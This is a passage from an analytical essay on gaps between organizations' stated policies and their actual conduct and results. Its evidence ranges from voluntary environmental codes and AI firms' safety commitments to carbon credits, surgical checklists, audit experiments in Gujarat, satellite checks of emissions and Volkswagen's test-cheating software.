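Other studies have found improvement at certified or self-policing sites. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities classed as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. They found that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than those without, even after accounting for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record.

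The improvement may come from only a few sites. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) estimated the effect of certification separately for heavy and light polluters among US manufacturers of transport equipment. They conclude that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms but that small firms may need other incentives or regulation. An earlier version, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, reports that certification reduced on-site toxic releases among the top 10% of sites by release but did not reduce off-site releases. If that is typical, studies of heavy polluters will be more likely to find a benefit than studies of ordinary sites.

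Levine and Toffel (2010) examined ISO 9001, a similar standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster and raised average pay more than similar companies without it. These differences were large. Injury rates, which the standard was not designed to reduce, fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Even with matching, some of the difference may arise because companies that expect to grow are more likely to seek certification.

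Short and Toffel (2010) come closest to explaining why some organizations keep their commitments. They studied US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were less likely to follow through.

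### Conditions under which codes bind

King and Lenox attribute the weak results of Responsible Care to the lack of penalties, and contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plants regulate one another. The institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The sociologist Joseph Rees, whose work they draw on, credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. He also notes that it had fewer members than the chemical association and that regulation had already reduced competition among those members, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the improvement.

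Penalties can't be the whole explanation, because ISO 14001 has only weak ones and Potoski and Prakash still found an improvement. The facilities they studied were major sources of air pollution, and regulators could already inspect and fine them. The certificate may have helped managers do what they were already under legal pressure to do. Short and Toffel's results support this reading. But environmental regulators also oversaw many chemical plants in Responsible Care, so government inspection alone doesn't explain why some programs worked and others didn't either.

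How organizations join also seems to matter. A site that seeks ISO 14001 has to prepare and pay for an audit, which should deter some managers who intend to do nothing. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care by joining their trade association, which they may have wanted to do for other reasons, and the dirtiest firms were more likely to be members. If a poor record predicts poor follow-through, as Short and Toffel found, many members were among the companies least likely to carry out the programme. The extra audits after 2005 did not change the membership.

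Surprise inspections should help because staff at the plating plant, for example, would have to test the water every week if they didn't know when the auditor was coming. But none of these studies isolates the effect of surprise. Requiring companies to report data all year round could have some of the same effect, if someone can check the data. Surprise is also not enough if the auditor has reasons to be lenient, and experiments suggest that auditors report more honestly when the company they audit does not choose and pay them.

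Customers can apply pressure that a trade association cannot, because they can take their orders elsewhere. King describes programmes that let buyers observe their long-term suppliers' improvement efforts. A supplier has a reason to follow its quality procedures every day if buyers visit the plant and reject faulty parts, but only a reason to pass the audit if they just ask for a copy of the certificate. This problem is more likely with environmental standards, because faulty parts affect the customer and waste water usually doesn't.

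The evidence best fits the view that codes change daily work when an outsider can observe the work itself and can take away something the organization needs if the work isn't done. Members must also be able and at least somewhat willing to comply. No study has varied all these conditions at once, so their relative importance is unknown.

### AI developers' voluntary commitments

Sixteen AI companies have signed voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in July 2023. Their promises included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company on eight commitments by looking for public evidence that it had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and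 the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies publicly disclose, not what they do. A company scores zero if it guards its weights closely but publishes nothing about it, and can score well by describing controls its engineers ignore. Security is especially hard to score this way because publishing the details might help a thief. The scores do show how little outsiders can verify, and in this respect the commitments resemble Responsible Care before 2005, when members assessed themselves.

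On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a successor, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and too new for anyone to have measured compliance. An external auditor could learn much more than a researcher reading company websites. But if the chemical industry's experience is a guide, the effect will depend on whether the auditor can examine what engineers do, and on what happens after a bad report.

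A company can also avoid a gap by changing its policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

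If Anthropic had left its pledge in place but carried on without adequate safeguards, this would have been policy-practice decoupling, and critics could have quoted the broken promise. Under the new policy, a company in a close race can do the same without breaking a promise. A certified factory can do something similar by lowering its own target before the next audit.

Anthropic made the change openly, which sets it apart from symbolic adoption. Withdrawing the pledge also suggests that the company expected consequences for breaking it, since it would otherwise have had little reason to withdraw it. But the change leaves anyone who was counting on a pause with less protection. Outsiders could notice the change because the original pledge was specific, whereas a company that had promised only to develop AI responsibly would not have needed to revise anything.

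## Carrying out a policy that does not reach its goal

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, has a system for finding and helping children who work on the cocoa farms that supply it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* uses this system as an example of means-ends decoupling. Nestlé put considerable effort into running it, including local training, but many years later the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on the farms.

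A company can carry out a policy in full and still miss its goal for several reasons. It may misunderstand the causes of the problem. A cocoa-farming family, for example, may send a child to work because it can't afford to hire an adult or because the nearest school is too far away, and training the parents changes neither. The results may be hard to observe, since the farms are remote and beans picked by children look the same as beans picked by adults. A rule that works in one district may also fail in another where incomes and schools are different.

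### Wijen's dilemma

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, calls a field "opaque" when observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, working out what causes what, and measuring the results. He argues that these difficulties push the people who write standards towards rules that are unlikely to achieve their purpose. He writes mainly about voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which certifies farmers and traders.

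Vague rules work badly in an opaque field. A farmer who has promised to promote social equity may not know what to change, or may copy a neighbour who has misunderstood the standard. A farmer who changes nothing will probably not be caught. Standard setters therefore write detailed, uniform rules, reward farmers who follow them, penalize those who don't, and teach everyone the same "best practices". These measures make compliance more likely, partly because inspectors can check specific rules.

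The same strictness can defeat the purpose of the standard. Fairtrade bans child labour, but a 2012 report by critics of the scheme found that many small farmers thought enforcing the ban could reduce their families' income and therefore their children's chances of going to school. Fairtrade also requires small farmers to join cooperatives, which the critics believed worsened exploitation by established cocoa bosses. Wijen adds that a ban on child labour may be feasible only for families with medium incomes, and that fixed fishing quotas may be counterproductive because fish migrate. Strict rules can also forbid better methods that people discover locally.

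Standard setters therefore face a dilemma. Stricter rules will lead more organizations to comply but may serve the goal less well, while looser rules let organizations adapt to local conditions but also make it easier for them to pretend to comply. Wijen thinks no standard can fully escape this dilemma in a highly opaque field, but he proposes three ways to reduce it.

- Standard setters can trace the indirect effects of a rule before adopting it, for example with simulations or scenarios for a particular region. These might show that in a very poor region it is better to limit children's hours and tasks, and make employers provide some schooling, than to ban child labour.
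- They can select members who share the standard's goals and encourage this through training and farmers' clubs. Members who want the result need fewer rules.
- They can keep a few principles for everyone and write separate rules for different conditions. Small fisheries in developing countries, for instance, have little data and may need a different standard from large ones.

The first and third remedies make compliance harder to check. An inspector who sees a child working on a farm knows that the farm has broken a ban on child labor, but an inspector enforcing a limit on hours must also find out how long the child has been working. The second remedy depends on judging people's motives, and Wijen admits that it would be naive to expect training to convert members who joined only for the money.

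His article is theoretical, and his evidence against Fairtrade's rules comes largely from one critical report. The article shows that strict rules can backfire, but not how often they do. He also limits the argument to opaque fields, and says that in athletics a few rules and strict drug tests need not get in the way of fair play.

### The dispute over whether goals stay fixed

Haack and Schoeneborn object that Wijen's dilemma assumes a static world. They expect goals to shift and some policies that exist only on paper to be put into practice, so they conclude that policy-practice decoupling may be how a standard eventually becomes effective. That would make it less urgent to enforce compliance from the start. They also argue that Wijen combines incompatible theories, one in which people create goals through interaction and another in which goals are fixed and a researcher can measure against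 them.

Wijen (2015) accepts in his reply, *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, that standards evolve and that symbolic adoption can become real. But he doubts that discussion will bring all the parties into agreement, because their interests differ. A company that wants higher profits has a reason to avoid expensive pollution controls, however often it meets the people who wrote the standard. He also rejects the theoretical complaint and calls the suggestion that scholars should leave questions of effectiveness alone "no less than outrageous".

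Wijen's argument about interests is stronger. The 1980s practice of announcing share buybacks and not completing them lasted because managers gained from it, and more dialogue with shareholders would probably not have changed that. Haack and Schoeneborn are right that a standard may look useless in its third year and work in its tenth, but finding out whether it is working in either year requires estimating what would have happened without it.

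### Comparing results with what would have happened anyway

An investigator can detect policy-practice decoupling by comparing what an organization promised with what it did. Detecting means-ends decoupling requires comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened without the policy. Researchers estimate the latter from similar organizations that did not adopt the policy, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, or from the same organization before it adopted the policy. They can also assign the policy at random.

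Carbon credits depend on this comparison. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The project's developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project and subtracts actual emissions. An outside auditor checks the result, and a registry issues the credits. Companies buy them mainly to offset their own emissions.

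Suppose a developer protects a forest and estimates that, without protection, loggers and farmers would have cleared 1,000 hectares in five years. They clear only 400, so the developer claims to have saved 600. If each hectare holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 300,000 credits. But similar unprotected forests nearby lost 550 hectares in the same period. The project therefore saved about 150 hectares, or 75,000 tonnes, which is a quarter of what it claimed. A company that used all the credits to offset 300,000 tonnes of its own emissions would have offset only 75,000.

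In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for 2,346 real projects. They combined 14 studies that had estimated the projects' emission reductions, usually by comparing each project with similar land or households outside it, with its own past, or with values from the scientific literature. They then divided the estimated reductions by the credits issued.

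| Project type | What the project does | Tonnes reduced per 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 abatement | Destroys a waste gas from chemical plants | 68 |
| Avoided deforestation | Protects forest from clearing | 25 |
| SF6 destruction | Destroys another industrial waste gas | 16 |
| Cookstoves | Gives households stoves that use less fuel | 11 |
| Wind power | Builds wind farms connected to the grid | No statistically significant reduction |
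| Improved forest management | Increases the carbon stored in managed forests, for example by logging less | No statistically significant reduction |

Overall, less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The projects had received almost a billion credits, so roughly 800 million tonnes of claimed reductions probably never happened.

A wind power project that sells carbon credits can deliver everything its developer promised and still achieve little. An auditor can visit and confirm that the turbines exist and produce electricity. But if the developer would have built them without the income from credits, the credits have not reduced emissions. The developer knows more than anyone else about whether this is true, and has a financial reason to deny it.

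The 16% figure covers only projects that account for about a fifth of all credits issued. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of waste management, industrial manufacturing or carbon capture. Most of the underlying studies are observational, so their estimates depend on how well the comparison cases match the projects. The assessment also left out the risk that a protected forest later burns down or that two parties count the same reduction, either of which would make the true share lower.

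Carbon credits also complicate Wijen's argument, because here flexible rules have damaged the goal. Probst and colleagues trace the problem partly to rules that let developers choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions, such as an optimistic estimate of how many households will use a new stove. More freedom helps when the people who have it want the result and know the local conditions, but developers earn more by overestimating their reductions. An independent body could set the estimate for each region, adapting it to local conditions without leaving the choice to the developer.

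### Diversity programmes

The effects of diversity programmes at US companies are similarly hard to isolate, because the share of women and black employees in management was rising at many companies, whatever programmes they had. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined several decades of federal workforce data from private employers with a survey of which programmes each employer had adopted and when. They could then compare changes in the makeup of management after a programme began with changes at workplaces that did not have it.

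Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers, both meant to reduce managers' bias, were least effective at increasing the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Gains were broadest when employers made someone responsible for results, such as a diversity officer or committee. Training and mentoring also worked better at these employers.

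A company whose policy is to give all its managers diversity training can prove with attendance records that it carried out the policy. But managers can attend the training and still promote the same kinds of people as before. A committee that reviews promotions every year may notice this. Employers that appoint such a committee may already care more about diversity, which could explain part of their better results.

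### Surgical checklists

The surgical team is supposed to go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist aloud at set points, confirming, for instance, that they have the right patient and are about to operate on the right part of the body. A 2009 study compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the checklist was introduced. According to *Surgical checklists*, deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%.

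In the Canadian province of Ontario, by contrast, David Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that introducing checklists had not significantly reduced deaths or complications. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation for the result was that teams had not actually used it.

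If Leape is right, Ontario had a policy-practice gap, because a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without anyone stopping to talk. If the teams did use the checklist properly, the gap was a means-ends one. Someone would have to watch the operations to find out which it was, because death rates and completed forms can't show this.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a 500-bed hospital in Chile, found that patients' odds of dying were almost 30% lower after the hospital introduced the checklist. The researchers suggest that the effect may depend on how good a hospital's care already is.

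Many other studies are too small to show whether the checklist works. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 965 orthopaedic operations in the United Kingdom in which deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6%. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is one or two patients. In an American study of 6,935 operations, overall mortality hardly changed. Wound infections fell by half in colorectal surgery but did not change significantly in any of the six other specialties listed. Even if the checklist has no effect, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one of seven specialties will show a significant change.

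*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarizes a Scottish study with a better comparison, which covered all admissions to Scotland's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Surgical mortality was almost flat before the checklist and fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing it. The total relative reduction was 36.6%. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general probably doesn't explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts may have contributed.

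The checklist probably saves lives where teams use it properly, but a 47% reduction in deaths is too much for most hospitals to expect. Unlike the Scottish study, the 2009 study had no comparison group, and hospitals that volunteer for a study may be unusually keen to make the checklist work.

### Why ineffective policies last

An organization may keep an ineffective policy because nobody compares its results with its goal, but there are other reasons. British police forces adopted policies that allowed officers to work part-time, yet the number of part-time posts rose only marginally. Dick (2015), in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, attributes the persistence of this gap to the "latent functions" of carrying out the policy, or effects that nobody officially intended. For example, a force might follow the policy but treat each part-time officer as a special case, which would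 confirm the belief that normal police work is full-time and discourage other officers from applying.

How an organization divides its work can also hide the gap. A 2022 study by Stål and Corvellec, cited in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, found that separating activities into different parts of an organization made managers less likely to notice that its policies were not achieving their goals. Separating activities in time made the gap seem legitimate. For example, a company that promises results by 2040 can treat ten years without progress as preparation.

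### What narrows the gap

Some organizations get closer to their goals by breaking rules. Dick and Coule (2020) found that charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify not complying with ineffective requirements that outsiders accepted. This is what we would expect from Wijen's argument, although a charity that only wanted less oversight could offer the same justification.

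*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* looks for an explanation inside companies. It uses 81 interviews and 70 documents to compare two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, all under pseudonyms. The four faced similar outside pressure, mainly from regulators, but their social responsibility programmes had different results. The researchers assessed 13 initiatives by whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought they had reached their goals. By this standard, five of seven initiatives succeeded at "SouthMining" and "WaterCo", while failures were more common at "NorthMining" and "TobaCo".

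At the two more successful companies, local managers found out what was happening at their own sites and changed the programmes accordingly. SouthMining consulted the community about its HIV programme, responded to local concerns and tracked how many employees took up treatment. Within three years, about 86% of its employees with HIV had registered, and nearly half of those had started therapy. The researchers altered published figures by up to 10% to protect the companies' anonymity. NorthMining and TobaCo concentrated on keeping their programmes the same everywhere. NorthMining required all its businesses to be accredited under the ISO 14000 environmental standards, and TobaCo made its responsible business programmes part of employees' job objectives.

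Managers' reasons for having the programmes also differed. At SouthMining and WaterCo, 12 of 45 interviewees said, unprompted, that social responsibility increases profits. None of the 36 interviewees at the other two companies did, and 17 of them described social responsibility as a way to reduce risk. The researchers think that managers who expected the programmes to eventually increase profits felt free to experiment. Managers who wanted protection from criticism needed consistent information to show shareholders and the media.

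SouthMining set up a whistleblowing programme to make its mines safer. Managers believed it had worked, but the evidence from the workers' side was negative. The researchers classified the programme as a failure despite the managers' view, because managers tend to be optimistic about their own initiatives. They say the people running it had not gathered the detailed local knowledge that the successful programmes relied on.

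All the study's results rest on what people thought had happened, which is a weakness given this disagreement between managers and workers. For some initiatives, the study relied on managers to report what the beneficiaries thought. The study did not compare communities that had a programme with similar ones that had none, so it can't show how many of SouthMining's employees would have found treatment elsewhere. Its explanation also comes from the same four companies it is supposed to explain, and nobody has yet tested it on others.

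If the researchers are right, the approach that works better is also harder for outsiders to monitor, as they acknowledge. An auditor can check fairly quickly whether 40 mines follow the same rule. If each mine has its own programme, the auditor has to learn what each programme is meant to achieve and then measure whether it has succeeded. A manager who has done nothing can also claim to be adapting to local circumstances.

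## Checking reported conduct against independent measurements

The strongest way to measure a policy-practice gap is to compare the organization's own report with an independent measurement of the same thing. Much of the evidence on codes and certificates lacks this comparison. King and Lenox, for example, judged Responsible Care by the chemical plants' self-reported emissions, so a plant that under-reported would have looked cleaner than it was.

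A single mismatch proves little. Suppose an auditor reports that a factory's smoke contains 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, just under the limit of 150, and an inspector measures 170 a week later. The auditor may have lied, or the factory may have burned worse coal that week. It is easier to tell with 200 factories, because honest variation raises some readings and lowers others. About as many factories should move from above the limit to below it as the other way round. If the second measurement is higher far more often than it is lower, the pattern has a cause other than chance, though not necessarily lying.

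The best studies of this kind deal with pollution, because outsiders can measure it with instruments. They compare measured pollution with a legal limit rather than a voluntary company promise, but the method is the same.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as sites do for ISO 14001, so an auditor who reports violations risks losing the client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

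Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years, and the others carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

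- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

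Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat measurements within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new system cut this by about four fifths. These are shares of readings, not plants, and the researchers took about seven readings per plant. Because the 29% is a net figure, readings that crossed the limit by chance in either direction should largely cancel out.

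The dust readings are the clearest sign that auditors made numbers up. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were over the limit. There were also more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to hide these plants, but writing down a number just under the limit is cheaper than measuring.

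Cleaning up for the audit can't explain much of the gap, even though plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were. Plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, and their gap nearly disappeared. Duflo and colleagues also found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

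About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

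The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an audit reported its pollution honestly.

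The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that it had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Two years may also be too short to see whether the engineers who repeat the measurements would eventually collude with the auditors.

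### Chinese smokestacks and satellite readings

Sending engineers to hundreds of factories is expensive and requires a regulator's permission. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) instead used satellite readings as the independent measurement.

In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power plants. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of gas in most of the country, and to 50 in crowded, badly polluted "key regions". Plants run their own smokestack monitors, which upload hourly readings to a public website. Penalties for falsifying these readings had been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so a manager who could not meet the new limit had a reason to cheat.

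A satellite measures the sulphur dioxide in the whole column of air, from every source in the area, so it can't isolate one smokestack. The researchers therefore averaged the satellite readings within 35 kilometres of each plant, and kept only the 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity in its circle. Even for these plants, the satellite readings should fall by less than the smokestack readings, because the other sources in the circle haven't changed.

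Outside the key regions, the two sources agreed reasonably well. After the deadline, sulphur dioxide fell by about 28% in the smokestack readings and 19% in the satellite readings. Among plants with at least 70% of local capacity, both fell by about 24%. In the key regions, the smokestack readings fell by about 40% and the satellite readings did not fall at all. (The article gives these changes in log points, in which a 40% fall appears as 51%.)

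Karplus and colleagues consider falsification plausible, and another pattern also suggests it. Plants sometimes reported that their pollution controls were not working properly, and data were then missing for an average of 19 days. In the key regions, reported compliance was substantially better after these episodes than before, while elsewhere it hardly changed.

A plant may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, so every published number could be true even if total emissions stayed the same. Or nearby factories might have polluted more, cancelling out the power plants' reductions. The researchers found no such increase, but they used data from the factories' own monitors, which are open to the same suspicion.

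The result for the key regions also rests on a small sample of 190 monthly observations, which works out at only seven or eight plants. The true fall in the smokestack readings could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62%. Cheating was not universal, because plants in the key regions reported exceeding the new limit in about half of all hours after the deadline, and they would have had no reason to invent readings that put them over it.

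### Accurate readings on untypical days

An accurate instrument can still mislead if people behave differently when it is on. Air monitoring in the United States has provided an unintended test of this for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit or face expensive controls on their factories. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the dates in advance.

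*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. The difference is small, but about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

The gap has few innocent explanations, because hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle. The monitored day moves through the week, falling on Sundays as often as on Tuesdays. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. At 490 sites that stopped operating, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared afterwards, although the official calendar continued. The gap was also larger when a county had most to lose. It was above 7% if particle levels in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero if the air had been clean.

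It is less clear who was responsible. A monitor measures a whole area's air, so a single factory gains little by cutting its emissions on monitored days. Local governments have more reason to act, and they follow the readings closely. When pollution is high, they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. But that increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so other activities must have contributed to the gap.

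The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports larger differences than Zou found. At sites that run every third day, it reports 9% higher fine-particle pollution on offline days, where Zou had found a difference of less than 0.3% that was not significant. It also reports a 4% difference at sites that are supposed to run every day, where Zou had found none.

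Zou and the EPA Office of Inspector General may disagree partly because they compared different sets of days. Zou compared scheduled days with unscheduled ones, whether or not the monitor was working. The Office of Inspector General used satellite and model data to compare days when a site was online with days when it was offline, as one of its staff explained in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). A daily site has no scheduled days off, so it goes offline only when equipment fails or somebody turns it off. If smoke or a heatwave damages equipment, the air will be dirtier on offline days even if nobody cheated.

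The inspectors also raise the possibility that local agencies switch monitors off when they expect high pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a statistical test for this, based on when shutdowns occur. Either cause could also explain some of the 9% at the sites that run every third day, so part of it may not be a response to the published calendar.

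According to the inspectors, 35.7% of the sites that run intermittently had worse air on average when they were offline. How worrying this is depends on how big a difference they counted, because about half of all sites would have at least slightly worse air on offline days by chance alone. Of the sites with worse air offline, 18% would go from meeting the national standard to failing it once the inspectors took the difference into account. The inspectors stress that their results don't show malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA agreed to restrict distribution of the calendar and to screen its sites regularly against other measurements.

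### Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road

Zou likens the pattern in US air to cheating on vehicle emissions tests, where pollution is also lower than normal during measurement. The best-known case is Volkswagen. Regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. In 2014, Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University published measurements from three diesel cars that they had fitted with portable instruments and driven on ordinary American roads.

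Researchers compared three cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides on the road with the legal limit. The two Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The extra strain that hills and hard acceleration put on an engine would explain some difference from the laboratory test, but hardly a factor of 35, and the BMW had coped with most of the same kinds of driving. Only one car of each model had been tested, so a faulty part was still possible, and Volkswagen at first told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. The regulators kept testing, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software that recognized the laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it. About half a million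 cars in the United States had the software.

The road tests showed the size of the gap, but finding its cause took further testing and an admission. Pollution data from Gujarat and China also show the size of a gap without showing its cause, and nobody admitted to anything in either place.

### Subtracting one rating from another

Most research on decoupling in companies' sustainability reports has no instrument to measure conduct directly. In *Decoupling in Sustainability Reporting*, Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán (2025) reviewed 74 articles published up to 2023, nearly half of them from the last two years of that period. They found that researchers use various proxies for the gap between reports and conduct. A common one subtracts a rating of a company's environmental and social performance from a rating of how much it discloses about that performance. Researchers class a company with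 a positive result as greenwashing and one with a negative result as "brownwashing", or saying less about its good conduct than it could.

The method is cheap and covers thousands of companies, including on subjects such as labour rights that satellites cannot measure. But errors in either rating can make a gap appear where none exists.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, all behave equally well and are completely honest about their conduct. Each deserves 60 out of 100 for disclosure and 60 for performance, but every rating is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, at random and with equal probability.

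| Disclosure rating | Performance rating | Apparent gap | Number of companies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | +20 | 25 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 70 | −20 | 25 |

A quarter of these honest companies appear to exaggerate by 20 points, and another quarter appear to be too modest.

Noise can also lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that poor performers exaggerate more, because the same error that lowers a company's performance rating also increases its gap. The average gap is +10 among the 50 companies with a performance rating of 50 and −10 among the 50 with a rating of 70, although none of these companies is a poor performer or exaggerates.

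When a researcher tests whether the average gap shrank after a new disclosure law, random errors largely cancel out across a thousand companies. They don't cancel out in a count of how many companies are greenwashing, because each company is classified by its own measurement, including any error. Errors that are not random are worse because they don't cancel out even in an average. For example, large companies can afford staff to write long reports, and may get higher disclosure ratings for that reason alone.

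The two ratings also lack a common unit. An auditor in Gujarat and the engineer who checks the reading both measure in milligrams, so a difference of zero means they agree. A disclosure score of 70 and a performance score of 60 are on different scales, so the 10-point difference between them has no clear meaning. Researchers can put both on the same scale, for instance by ranking the companies on each, but then the average gap is always zero. If every company in the sample exaggerated equally, the ranks would not change and the method would find no greenwashing.

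The performance rating may not be independent either, because rating agencies get much of their information from what companies publish. A company that successfully hides bad conduct can therefore score well on both reporting and performance and show no gap. A good reporting score is not much reassurance. Cepêda and colleagues describe a 2016 study of six Dutch companies that ranked high in two rankings of sustainability reporting. The researchers examined how the companies managed their disclosures and found that three were decoupling.

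Rating the companies again is a partial remedy. If a second pair of agencies rated the 100 invented companies and made errors unrelated to the first pair's, only about 6 of the 25 apparent exaggerators would show the same gap again, while a company that really exaggerated would tend to show it both times. This works only if the new agencies have other sources of information, because agencies that read the same company reports will probably repeat some of the same mistakes.

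## How many hidden gaps come to light

Engineers in Gujarat and researchers with satellite data could check what organizations had reported. Nobody checks most organizations this way, so figures on misconduct usually cover only the cases somebody happened to find. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a Texas Law Review article, points out that the US government measures the rate of most types of crime but not of corporate crime.

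The known cases are the product of two quantities:

share of organizations with a known gap = prevalence × detection likelihood

Detection likelihood is the share of existing gaps or violations that outsiders come to know about. If the public record shows that investigators caught fraud at 3% of firms, it may be that 3% committed fraud and investigators caught them all, or that 30% did and investigators caught one in ten. Similarly, a rise in cases can mean better detection or more misconduct. Telling these apart requires independent information about either the detection rate or the amount of misconduct.

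### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of all large US listed companies. That autumn an accounting scandal broke at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, and Andersen collapsed as a result. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the books they took over. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar scandals.

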